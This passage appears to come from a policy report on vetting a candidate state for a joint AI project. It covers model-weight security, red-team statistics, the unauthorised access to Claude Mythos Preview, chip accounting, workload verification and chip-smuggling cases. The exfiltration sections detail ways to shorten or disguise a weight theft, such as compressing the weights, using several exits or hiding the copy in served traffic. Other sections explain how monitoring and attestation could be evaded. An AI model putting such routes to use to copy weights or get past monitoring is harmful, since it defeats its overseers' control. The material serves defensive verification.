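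The two trusted claims are the hardest to improve. Thiergart and colleagues propose X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware. They warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other defences. The fictional candidate has 100,000 chips, and reviewers might examine a few dozen. Those checks could catch crude tampering with individual machines. But if someone had altered the chip design, every chip in the sample would have the same flaw, and reviewers would have no clean one for comparison.

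RAND reports that most sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years. Many of its national security experts also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A candidate with no record of theft may therefore still have had model weights stolen.

### How long it takes to copy 2 terabytes

The candidate's flagship model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to copy it through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. At 1 gigabit a second, the copy would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A security team that checks its alerts every morning would have eighteen chances to notice the slow copy, but could miss the fast one because it can finish between checks.

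Reviewers can check the limit without waiting 18 days by sending a 1-gigabyte dummy file. At 10 megabits a second, the file should take a little over 13 minutes. If it arrives in ten seconds, the limit is not working. Reviewers should also find out whether the limit is set in software or built into the hardware. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can change a software setting in a moment, but somebody has to go into the room to raise a hardware limit.

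A competent thief would look for ways to shorten the 18.5 days:

- Storing each weight less precisely could halve the file, and the copy would then take about 9 days. The stolen model might perform slightly worse.
- If the enclave has five exits, each with its own 10-megabit limit, the thief could use them all and finish in under 4 days. Reviewers therefore have to count the exits as well as time one of them.
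- A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and no network limit applies to it. The two-person rule and searches at the door have to deal with that.

A thief might also copy the weights more slowly to avoid detection. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the copy would take about 185 days and look much more like ordinary traffic. For a copy at the full permitted rate to take a year, the developer would have to set the limit at about half a megabit a second.

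The limit is much harder to meet if the model serves the public. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million users each receive 1,000 words a day, at about 6 bytes a word. The developer then sends out 0.6 terabytes of text daily, or 56 megabits a second on average, more than five times the 10-megabit limit. Every 3.3 days it sends out as much text as the whole model takes up, and a thief could try to hide the weights in it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Given this arithmetic, the two camps could both be right about different systems. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that uses its best models internally for AI research, which requires sending out far less data.

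### What ten failed attacks can show

In a red-team test, authorised attackers try to get the dummy file out. Success shows that the route they used works and that the candidate has to close it, but a failure is harder to interpret.

Suppose the attackers make ten independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

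*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 59% chance of getting the weights. Bringing the bound down to 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and bringing it down to 1% would take 299. If each attempt takes three weeks, a single team would need almost three and a half years to make 59 attempts.

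Even the 26% holds only if the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. A team that tries ten times with the same tools and starting account may make the same mistake each time, in which case reviewers learn little more than they would from one attempt. Reviewers can make the attempts more independent by varying the teams, starting points and methods. For instance, one team might begin with a stolen laptop and another with a cleaner's badge.

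The bound also applies only to attackers no better than the testers. A team of six working for three weeks spends 18 person-weeks. The attacker in the SL5 draft, with 1,000 people over two years, would spend about 104,000, nearly 6,000 times as much, and would know flaws that nobody has published. A clean test by a good commercial team may support a claim about security against criminals, but even repeated clean tests by such a team would not be evidence about security against the best intelligence agencies.

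Reviewers can narrow this gap by giving their attackers a head start. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to act as an insider. The team then doesn't spend its three weeks learning what a patient spy would learn in two years. Reviewers can also assume that one layer of security has already failed and start the team behind it. If the attackers start with an administrator's password and still cannot move the weights file, the members learn much more than they would from a team that never got past the login page. The candidate will find this approach intrusive, and it increases the harm that a leaked report could do.

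### Where leading developers stood in 2026

Members also need to know what good security looks like elsewhere, since they can hardly demand from a newcomer what none of them has achieved. The public evidence is thin, consisting of developers' descriptions of their own defences and a few outside estimates.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside essay written after the security incidents of spring 2026, rates frontier developers' defences as broadly equivalent to SL3, enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. The essay rates the companies as a group and does not explain how it arrived at SL3, so a reviewer should treat the rating as informed opinion.

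Developers' own claims are more specific but no better verified. According to the same essay, Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it allows only approved programs to run on some systems, a measure from RAND's SL4 list. The company also said it limits outgoing data, but it does so through the network, while RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4. The essay finds some signs of similar steps at OpenAI, with less public detail. These statements show at most that a company has adopted some SL4 measures. A reviewer would grade them as trusted until someone compares them with the company's records or, better, times a transfer.

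The essay also warns that a developer's most dangerous models may be ones it never releases. Some of these internal models have no safety restrictions, and researchers have deliberately trained others to behave badly or to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI accepts in its safety framework that a model with critical capabilities needs extra protection even if it is never released, but the essay describes the details as vague or missing. Reviewers of the fictional candidate should ask for a list of all internal models before agreeing that the 2-terabyte flagship is the one to test.

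If the SL3 estimate is roughly right, a candidate at SL3 would be at least as secure as the leading companies, but a leading state could still steal model weights from it. Members would have to decide whether to accept that risk, raise their own defences along with the newcomer's, or keep the weights in one place and give everyone else API access.

### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Selected organisations could use it for defence. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group got in partly through the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was located from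 information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The evidence for this account is fairly good. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Bloomberg's source said that the group still had access and was not using the model for cyberattacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, later reported Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access. These reports describe unauthorised use of the model, which is a smaller loss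 than theft of the weights, because a thief with a copy of the weights would still have the model after Anthropic closed the account.

Anthropic's documents would probably have reassured reviewers on 6 April. They might have read a policy of restricted access, a list of approved partners and a contract with the supplier. A day later, the access log could have shown normal activity on a genuine contractor's account. All of these records could have been accurate, but reviewers would not have learned from them that a contractor might let friends in, that outsiders could guess the model's location, or that a break-in at a different company had given those outsiders a clue to it.

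A red-team test designed around suppliers might have found the weakness. Reviewers could give the attackers an ordinary contractor's account and everything that has already leaked about the developer, then ask them to reach a model that the account should not open. Afterwards, reviewers could ask the security team when it noticed the attack. In the fictional candidate, the government or the developer must get the suppliers' consent before such a test. The list of 1,500 people with sensitive access should include suppliers' staff, and reviewers ought to check early whether it does.

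### Research know-how

Members of a joint project would also share methods, and most of the defences described so far do little to protect those methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the scheme for weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It counts 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five insight security levels, again matched to five classes of attacker. Each builds on an appropriate level of protection for the weights, since someone who steals a model can work out some of the methods behind it.

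These secrets can be worth as much as hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. If that pace continued, stealing eight months of progress would help a rival with 100,000 chips roughly as much as another 100,000 chips would.

Technical know-how also takes up little space. A page describing a new training method might be 5 kilobytes, which would pass through the 10-megabit-per-second limit in four thousandths of a second. A researcher can also simply remember the idea. Weights sit on servers that a developer can count and isolate, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human routes, including careless talk at conferences, highly feasible for every class of attacker,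 including amateurs. Leading developers have lost such information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned about the company's technology, and that Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code by mistake in March 2026.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation as the central defence, which means that fewer people know the whole method and fewer machines hold it. Reviewers can test part of this by logging in as an engineer from one team and seeing how much of another team's code, notes and messages they can find in a day. They can also ask how many of the 1,500 people could describe the complete training method. An answer of 40 would mean the candidate has real compartments, while 1,200 would mean it relies on confidentiality agreements instead. The number would be documented evidence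 at best, because access records show what people may open, not what colleagues have told them.

At the higher insight levels, developers would have to restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communication. This would be awkward for any company, and more so for a joint project, whose members join partly to exchange research. The members could give a newcomer access to some lines of research and withhold others until it has shown that it can keep the first ones secret.

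### Developers that publish their weights

Some candidate states will have a developer that releases its models for anyone to download. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public, and reviewers should not assign a security level to such a model. They also should not count its publication as a security failure, since the developer released the weights deliberately.

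Reviewers can still examine whatever the developer keeps to itself, which may include unreleased models, stronger internal versions and research secrets. The developer also has to protect each new model until its release, and reviewers can test all these defences in the usual way. If it publishes everything quickly, there may be very little to test, and reviewers would have only its plans for guarding the joint project's weights to assess. The project's members could then ask it to store a 2-terabyte dummy model for several months under the same rules as a real one, and let testers try to steal it.

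Members will also want to know whether the developer would keep publishing its models after it joins. Reviewers can read its licence terms and any undertaking to keep joint models closed, but they have to take its future conduct on trust. Even under a ban on releasing the joint model, the developer could use the project's methods to improve its own model and then publish that model, allowing outsiders to recover some of the methods by studying the weights.

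## Counting data centres and AI chips

Members of a joint project count a candidate state's AI chips to check that the chips it offers to contribute exist, and to find out whether it has others on which it could secretly run a shared model. Compute accounting serves both purposes by providing a reconciled record of how many AI chips the state holds, where they are and, where possible, what they compute.

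Nuclear facilities send the IAEA an itemised list of their material, which the agency compares with its inspectors' findings to detect losses (Krawec, 2026). In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec proposes a similar hardware list for data centres but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body can compel companies to submit one. A pre-admission review largely avoids this problem, since members can refuse to consider a candidate that submits no list.

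| Step | What it shows | How a candidate could evade it | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the candidate claims, in figures that reviewers can check | Leave out chips or whole sites | Trusted |
| Supplier and customs records | How many chips entered the country | Buy through intermediaries; make chips at home | Documented |
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings with heavy cooling, and their rough capacity | Use small or underground sites; release the heat into water | Observed for the building, but not for the number of chips |
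| Grid connections and power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Generate power privately; pose as another industry | Observed with the reviewers' own meters, documented from bills |
| On-site counts and serial numbers | That the declared chips are where they should be | Move chips between halls; change labels | Observed |
| Search for undeclared sites | Any site that reviewers find | Keep sites small and staff loyal | Observed if they find one, trusted if they do not |

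### The chip balance

The declaration should give the address, owner and operator of every site, and the type and serial number of each chip. Reviewers then compare it with suppliers' sales records and customs data. For the fictional candidate, suppliers record deliveries of 118,000 chips.

| Entry | Chips | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 118,000 | Suppliers' records, compared with customs data | Documented |
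| Declared in data centres | −100,000 | On-site counts and samples | Observed where reviewers counted, documented elsewhere |
| Re-exported | −9,000 | Export papers | Documented |
| Retired or in small sites | −4,000 | Disposal certificates and inventories | Documented |
| Unexplained | 5,000 | None | None |

The unexplained chips are about 4% of deliveries, and there may be an innocent explanation for them. Some could still be in crates. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates the size of AI data centres, assumes a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. A candidate that buys 20,000 chips a year would then have 5,000 waiting for installation at any time. The two sides may also be counting in different units. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so a candidate that lists 5,000 superchips as 5,000 chips would seem to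 be missing 5,000 processors. Reviewers should ask to see the crates and convert both counts to the same unit before they suspect a hidden cluster.

On the other hand, 5,000 may be too low. If the 9,000 chips with re-export papers never left the country, up to 14,000 could be in hidden sites. If the 4,000 retired or scattered chips are not where the records place them either, that figure rises to 18,000. Reviewers can ask the supposed recipient countries to confirm that the 9,000 arrived, and can visit some of the small sites. Scrapped chips are harder to check, since a disposal certificate is easy to write and a crushed circuit board may have no readable serial number.

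The balance also misses any chips that the candidate made itself or bought second-hand through a third country. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave roughly a million untraced.

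Epoch AI bases its sales figures on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). For a review, members would want the manufacturers' own shipment lists, and they may be able to get them because few companies make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced logic chips.

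### What satellites can see

Outsiders can check part of the declaration without the candidate's permission. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and computing power equal to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Earlier that month, Epoch estimated that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

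AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment around the building or on the roof. The analysts look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because this combination distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers draw and how many chips there are. For a Google building in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers with two fans each provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

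Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a candidate with 100,000 declared chips, errors within that range would give estimates from about 71,000 to 140,000 chips, although errors at separate sites might partly cancel out. Satellite images could therefore expose a candidate if half of its declared chips did not exist, but they could not reveal 5,000 undeclared chips.

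Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site close to the candidate in scale, a campus in Inner Mongolia that had the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The analysts judged that a building was running when they saw streaks of colour on its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In one case they also noted cars parked in front. A local government announcement helped them predict when the next building would open. For a further building, due in 2028, they assume about 76,000 of Huawei's newer chips, which would add only as much computing power as 37,000 H100s. If a declaration gave the number of chips but not their types, an estimate of computing power based on it could be wrong by a factor of about two.

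Coverage is much patchier outside the United States and for small sites. In September, only three of the database's 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The method can miss even large sites. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

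### What the electricity meter shows

A running chip uses electricity whatever it computes, so power gives reviewers a second estimate. An H100 alone draws about 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for the surrounding equipment in some recent servers, and by another 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses in the building. With these factors, an H100 accounts for about 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts at full load.

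Other estimates are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the candidate's declared stock would draw 140 megawatts.

That figure is too low for many current chips. Teague and colleagues consider 200 megawatts plausible for a large cluster with newer hardware, and by January 2026 Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the newer B300, according to The Decoder. If reviewers assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip when the chips drew 2, they would estimate that a 140-megawatt site had 100,000 chips when it had only 70,000. They need to know the mix of chip types before they can estimate the number of chips from power use.

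Even with the right figure per chip, the method is imprecise. A 10% error in 140 megawatts is 14 megawatts, enough for 10,000 chips, and the 5,000 unexplained chips would need only 7 megawatts. Idle time makes the estimate worse. Epoch AI says AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the declared chips might draw an average of 84 to 112 megawatts. If the candidate claimed 80% and its chips ran at 60%, the 28-megawatt difference could power 20,000 undeclared chips at full load.

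Reviewers can do better by metering one hall at a time. They could ask the operator to run all 8,000 chips in a hall at full load for an hour, which should draw about 11.2 megawatts, and then measure the same hall when idle. These readings would give them a power figure for the candidate's own chips, which they could use to check the other halls.

The grid operator's records may also point to undeclared sites. Data centres draw a high, steady load, so reviewers could ask for a list of all customers with that pattern. The list would also contain cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A site with its own generators might not be on the list. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mention that a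 state could put a data centre inside a power plant to hide its consumption.

### Counting and sampling on site

Reviewers can count chips with today's technology once the candidate gives them access to its data centres. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that governments could start in-person counts almost immediately if they agreed on access. One of Nvidia's large GB200 servers contains 72 processors and fills a rack, so a hall with 8,000 processors would have about 111 racks. Reviewers could walk past all of them in a morning, but they would have to open some, because racks are often partly empty. Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for Horinger.

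A serial number ties each chip to a line in the declaration. Reading all 100,000 serial numbers would be slow, but reviewers can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose 1% of the entries, or 1,000, are false because the chip is missing or of another type. By the same arithmetic as for failed red-team attacks, checking 299 random entries gives reviewers a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 100 entries were false, checking 299 would give them about a 26% chance, and they would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

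Reviewers will not find the 5,000 unexplained chips by sampling the declaration, because those chips are not in it. They should draw another 299 from the suppliers' list of 118,000 deliveries and ask the candidate to produce each chip or explain where it went. If 5,000 are missing, this sample would contain about 13 of them. The buyers and delivery dates of those 13 could show whether the gap comes from a single late shipment or from one customer who has been losing chips for years. Reviewers can also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the declaration to find undeclared chips at declared sites.

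A dishonest candidate could move chips from hall to hall ahead of the reviewers, or swap the labels. Seals, cameras and visits to several halls on the same day make it harder to move chips this way. Reviewers can check the labels by also reading each chip's serial number electronically, though an operator may have altered the software that reports it.

### Where the missing chips could be

If the 5,000 unexplained chips are all in one place, they form a 7-megawatt site. Researchers disagree about how likely anyone is to find it. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising, because the heat from many chips is hard to mask even when the building is hidden. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably conceal each cluster of 5,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of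 reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s.

They attribute this limit mainly to the cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building that small. An operator with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

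The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it, the largest of which had 3.2 megawatts. The study included no sites between those two sizes, so it does not directly show whether the program would recognise a site of 7 megawatts. It also did not cover deliberate concealment. If a state tries to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even a secret site of 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one that large would be difficult.

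The optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they have different sites in mind. Wasil and colleagues claim success mainly for large facilities. They accept that a state could weaken detection by spreading the chips over smaller ones, building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. For a 7-megawatt site, the evidence favours the pessimists, so satellite images that show nothing suspicious should not reassure members.

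A cluster on the seabed would be hard to detect by its heat, but Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely choose an underground or disguised site on land. A seabed cluster would require pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which outsiders can watch, and its chips would be hard to repair underwater. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 5,000 chips would have two or three interruptions a day.

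That upkeep may also reveal a hidden site on land, because technicians have to know where it is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up. How well these work depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Reviewers could interview people who used to repair chips at the declared sites. They could also look for unexplained spending. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as typical, a 7-megawatt site would cost about $210 million, including its chips.

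A state may also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s that a state splits between 20 sites of 5,000 each. They suggest that a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford a cost increase of, for example, 30%. The fictional candidate could split its 5,000 chips between ten sites of 500 chips and 0.7 megawatts each. Training would then depend on links between the sites, which are slower than the cables inside a data centre. Google has trained a Gemini model across several data centres, but when Scher and Thiergart wrote, most research on training over much slower links had been small in scale.

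Whether 5,000 missing chips matter depends on what the members plan to share. If the chips are H100s, they have about a third of one per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, so the candidate could hardly train a leading model on them. They would need about 177 days to do what Meta's cluster could do in 54. Running an existing model takes far less computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could just hold the 2-terabyte flagship model, and 5,000 could hold 200 copies. Members that plan to hand over weights therefore have a stronger reason to pursue the missing chips than members that offer only API access.

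### Chips rented abroad

A developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. If the candidate's developer rented 20,000 chips in a neighbouring state, none of them would appear in the balance, even though they would outnumber the unexplained chips four to one. Foreign customers may also be using some of the 100,000 chips inside the candidate's borders. Reviewers therefore need separate accounts of the chips on the candidate's territory and the chips that its government and companies can use.

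The difference may be large for some states. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Satellite images don't help much, because they show a building but not its customers. Epoch AI says deals between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret.

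Reviewers can read the developer's rental contracts and bills, and check whether its own and rented chips together could have trained the models it has released. Members can also ask cloud companies in their own countries which customers from the candidate state rent large numbers of chips. The companies may not know, since a customer can rent in small lots through shell companies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two required computing providers to check their customers. Rentals that match the provider's records count as documented, but reviewers have to trust the claim that there are no others.

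### Whether to follow the chips or the buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments mainly track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding secret data centres. They argue that small sites are hard to find and that most data centres are irrelevant, since more than 80% of the industry's power went to non-AI work in 2024. Some also run classified government networks, so inspecting them all would cause a lot of friction for little gain. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce the world's AI chips.

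Chip tracking is weaker in a pre-admission review because the candidate already has its chips, and some may have changed hands several times before anybody tracked them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments can track new chips however small clusters become, but that existing chips get harder to find as clusters shrink. By contrast, outsiders can photograph data centre buildings without help from the owner or the chip maker.

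For a candidate that imports all its chips, reviewers would do best to start with the chip balance and check it against the data centres. If the candidate makes its own chips, as China does, its government may control the production records as well as the declaration. Reviewers would then have to inspect the factories and rely more on what they can see of the data centres. Scher and Thiergart also want governments to monitor data-centre construction, so the dispute is mostly about which method to trust when their results differ.

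### What the chips compute

A count of 8,000 chips would be the same whether they only answered customers' questions or also trained a secret model at night. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying how chips are used into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and that there is no undeclared work.

Reviewers can partly check for undeclared work on known chips by accounting for the chips' running time. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the candidate's logs convincingly account for 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million equal what the 5,000 missing chips would provide if they ran all month, so the gap in the logs is as serious as the missing chips.

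An operator could also invent jobs to fill the gap. A verifier could check for this by picking jobs from the log at random and running them again in a neutral data centre. The odds of catching a false entry are the same as for serial numbers, provided that the verifier can recognise one. This is hard because an operator might write programs that pass the check without being genuine work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such programs among the unsolved research problems.

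Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the outer edge of a data centre, where it would have to cover every link to the outside world. It would make the results of secret work harder to smuggle out, but would not directly prevent the work. Taps between the chips could record parts of the computation itself. Operators may fear that a tap will leak their secrets. To address this, nacicankaya suggests in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the tap be simple enough for both sides to inspect and that the operator be able to see every bit it sends to the verifier.

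With attestation, the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its location or the software it runs. For location, servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, since nothing travels faster than light. But anyone who extracts the key can use another machine to answer in the chip's place, and MIRI says current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

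Other researchers try to identify what a chip is computing from outside it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current a chip draws, and cites recordings from Nvidia H200s in which training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to identify work from physical signals. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to deceive reviewers, but think it would be easier if reviewers could first record examples of work whose code they had seen.

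They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a link to everything else that is fast enough to send out text but too slow to join a large training run. Hardware that slows the theft of model weights might also help limit these connections.

| Method | State of development in 2026 | What a review could use now |
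|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | In ordinary use | Documented evidence, after comparison with meters and bills |
| Re-running sampled jobs | Worked out on paper; no cluster that rival states both trust | A few repeats on the candidate's machines, as documented evidence |
| Network taps | Published designs | Nothing yet |
| Attestation of software | Available in part on Nvidia chips, but doubtful against leading states | Documented evidence, if reviewers trust the chips |
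| Attestation of location | Needs better protection for the keys | A cross-check on the declared addresses, where chips support it |
| Current and power sensors | Research | Rough power readings for each hall |
| Limits on connections | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology | A timed transfer, if the candidate has installed the limits |

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until research and testing have advanced considerably. For now, reviewers will mostly have to look for contradictions between ordinary records. For example, if the log lists a hall as idle on a Sunday night but the meter shows 11 megawatts, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy. A candidate that falsifies both records consistently would probably pass the review.

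## Judging whether chip export controls are enforced

A candidate may account for every chip on its territory and still let chips pass through to buyers whom other states have barred. Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before sending sensitive goods abroad. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place that its export licence does not allow. Members need to know how many chips are diverted through the candidate, because the project's own chips may soon pass through the same ports. They also need to know who has access to chips in the candidate's data centres, because a barred company can rent chips there without owning any.

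In the fictional candidate, reviewers would start with the 9,000 re-exported chips, which may never have reached the buyers named in their export papers.

### Law, capacity and results

Reviewers should examine the law, the capacity to enforce it and the results separately, because a state can have strict export laws and nobody to enforce them, or a busy customs service with no legal power over the relevant chips.

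| Part of the system | Evidence | What reviewers can do | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Control list, licensing rules, penalties, powers to inspect and seize | Check that the list covers current AI chips; read how the rules treat re-exports, goods in transit, brokers and rented computing | Documented |
| Capacity | Numbers of licensing officers, customs inspectors and engineers | Interview them; show an inspector an open server and ask which chips are in it | Tested |
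| Results | Refused licences, end-use checks, seizures, prosecutions | Read a sample of case files and repeat some of the checks | Observed for the repeated checks, documented for the rest |

Reviewers can find gaps in the law most easily by asking what an officer could do in a particular case, such as when a crate of chips has legally left the United States, reached the candidate's main port and is about to leave for a barred buyer. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised firm action against businesses that use the country to get around them. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including the cloud provider Megaspeed, over potential false declarations in server purchases. If the candidate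 does not itself control re-exports of chips, its officers too may need to find a false statement before they can act.

A candidate's capacity to enforce its controls depends partly on how many end-use checks it can carry out. In these checks, an official visits a site to see that a chip is where its licence says. Five inspectors who can each make 40 visits a year can carry out 200 checks. If the candidate licenses 2,000 consignments a year, nine out of ten would get no visit. Inspectors also need to recognise what they are looking at, so a few engineers may be more useful than a larger number of generalists.

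Enforcement results are the hardest evidence to interpret. The number of prosecutions depends on how many diversions take place, what share of them the authorities detect, and how many of the detected cases they take to court. If they prosecute every case they detect and bring two in a year, there may have been four diversions, of which they caught half, or 200, of which they caught 1%. A low number of refused licences is just as ambiguous, because exporters may know the rules and not apply for forbidden sales, or the licensing office may approve almost everything.

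### How smugglers got chips to China

Recent prosecutions give reviewers an idea of the smuggling schemes the candidate's officers would face. In the largest case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a senior vice president of the American company Super Micro Computer and two associates with conspiring to smuggle the company's servers, which contained Nvidia chips, to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers, then sent much of the equipment on to China.

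The alleged scheme got past inspectors. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummy units and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also describe a recording from December 2025, made the day before US officials were due to inspect, in which a broker and other people swap serial-number stickers with the help of a hair dryer.

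Other smugglers allegedly relied on false names and paperwork. Janford Realtor, the supposed buyer in a Florida case, had never completed a property deal. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the sellers received their money by wire transfer from China. Prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a brand that does not exist. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, businessman Greg Lui allegedly gave Malaysia and Singapore, which required no licence at the time, as final destinations.

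| Case | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (United States) | Servers worth $2.5 billion ordered in 2024 and 2025, at least $510 million of them diverted | One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, one pleaded not guilty, one is at large |
| Lui (United States) | Servers worth more than $300 million, 2023–2024 | Arrest announced in October 2026 |
| Keelung (Taiwan) | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips | Indictment of nine people in August 2026 |
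| Janford Realtor (United States) | At least 50 H200 chips and several batches of H100s | Charges against four people in November 2025 |

Most of these figures are prosecutors' allegations, which a court may reject. The evidence about Megaspeed is even weaker because it comes from press reports. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Like the 5,000 unexplained chips in the fictional candidate's balance, the difference of about 50,000 could have an innocent explanation.

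### Estimates of the total

Researchers have tried to work out how many chips the known cases leave out. They express most totals in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
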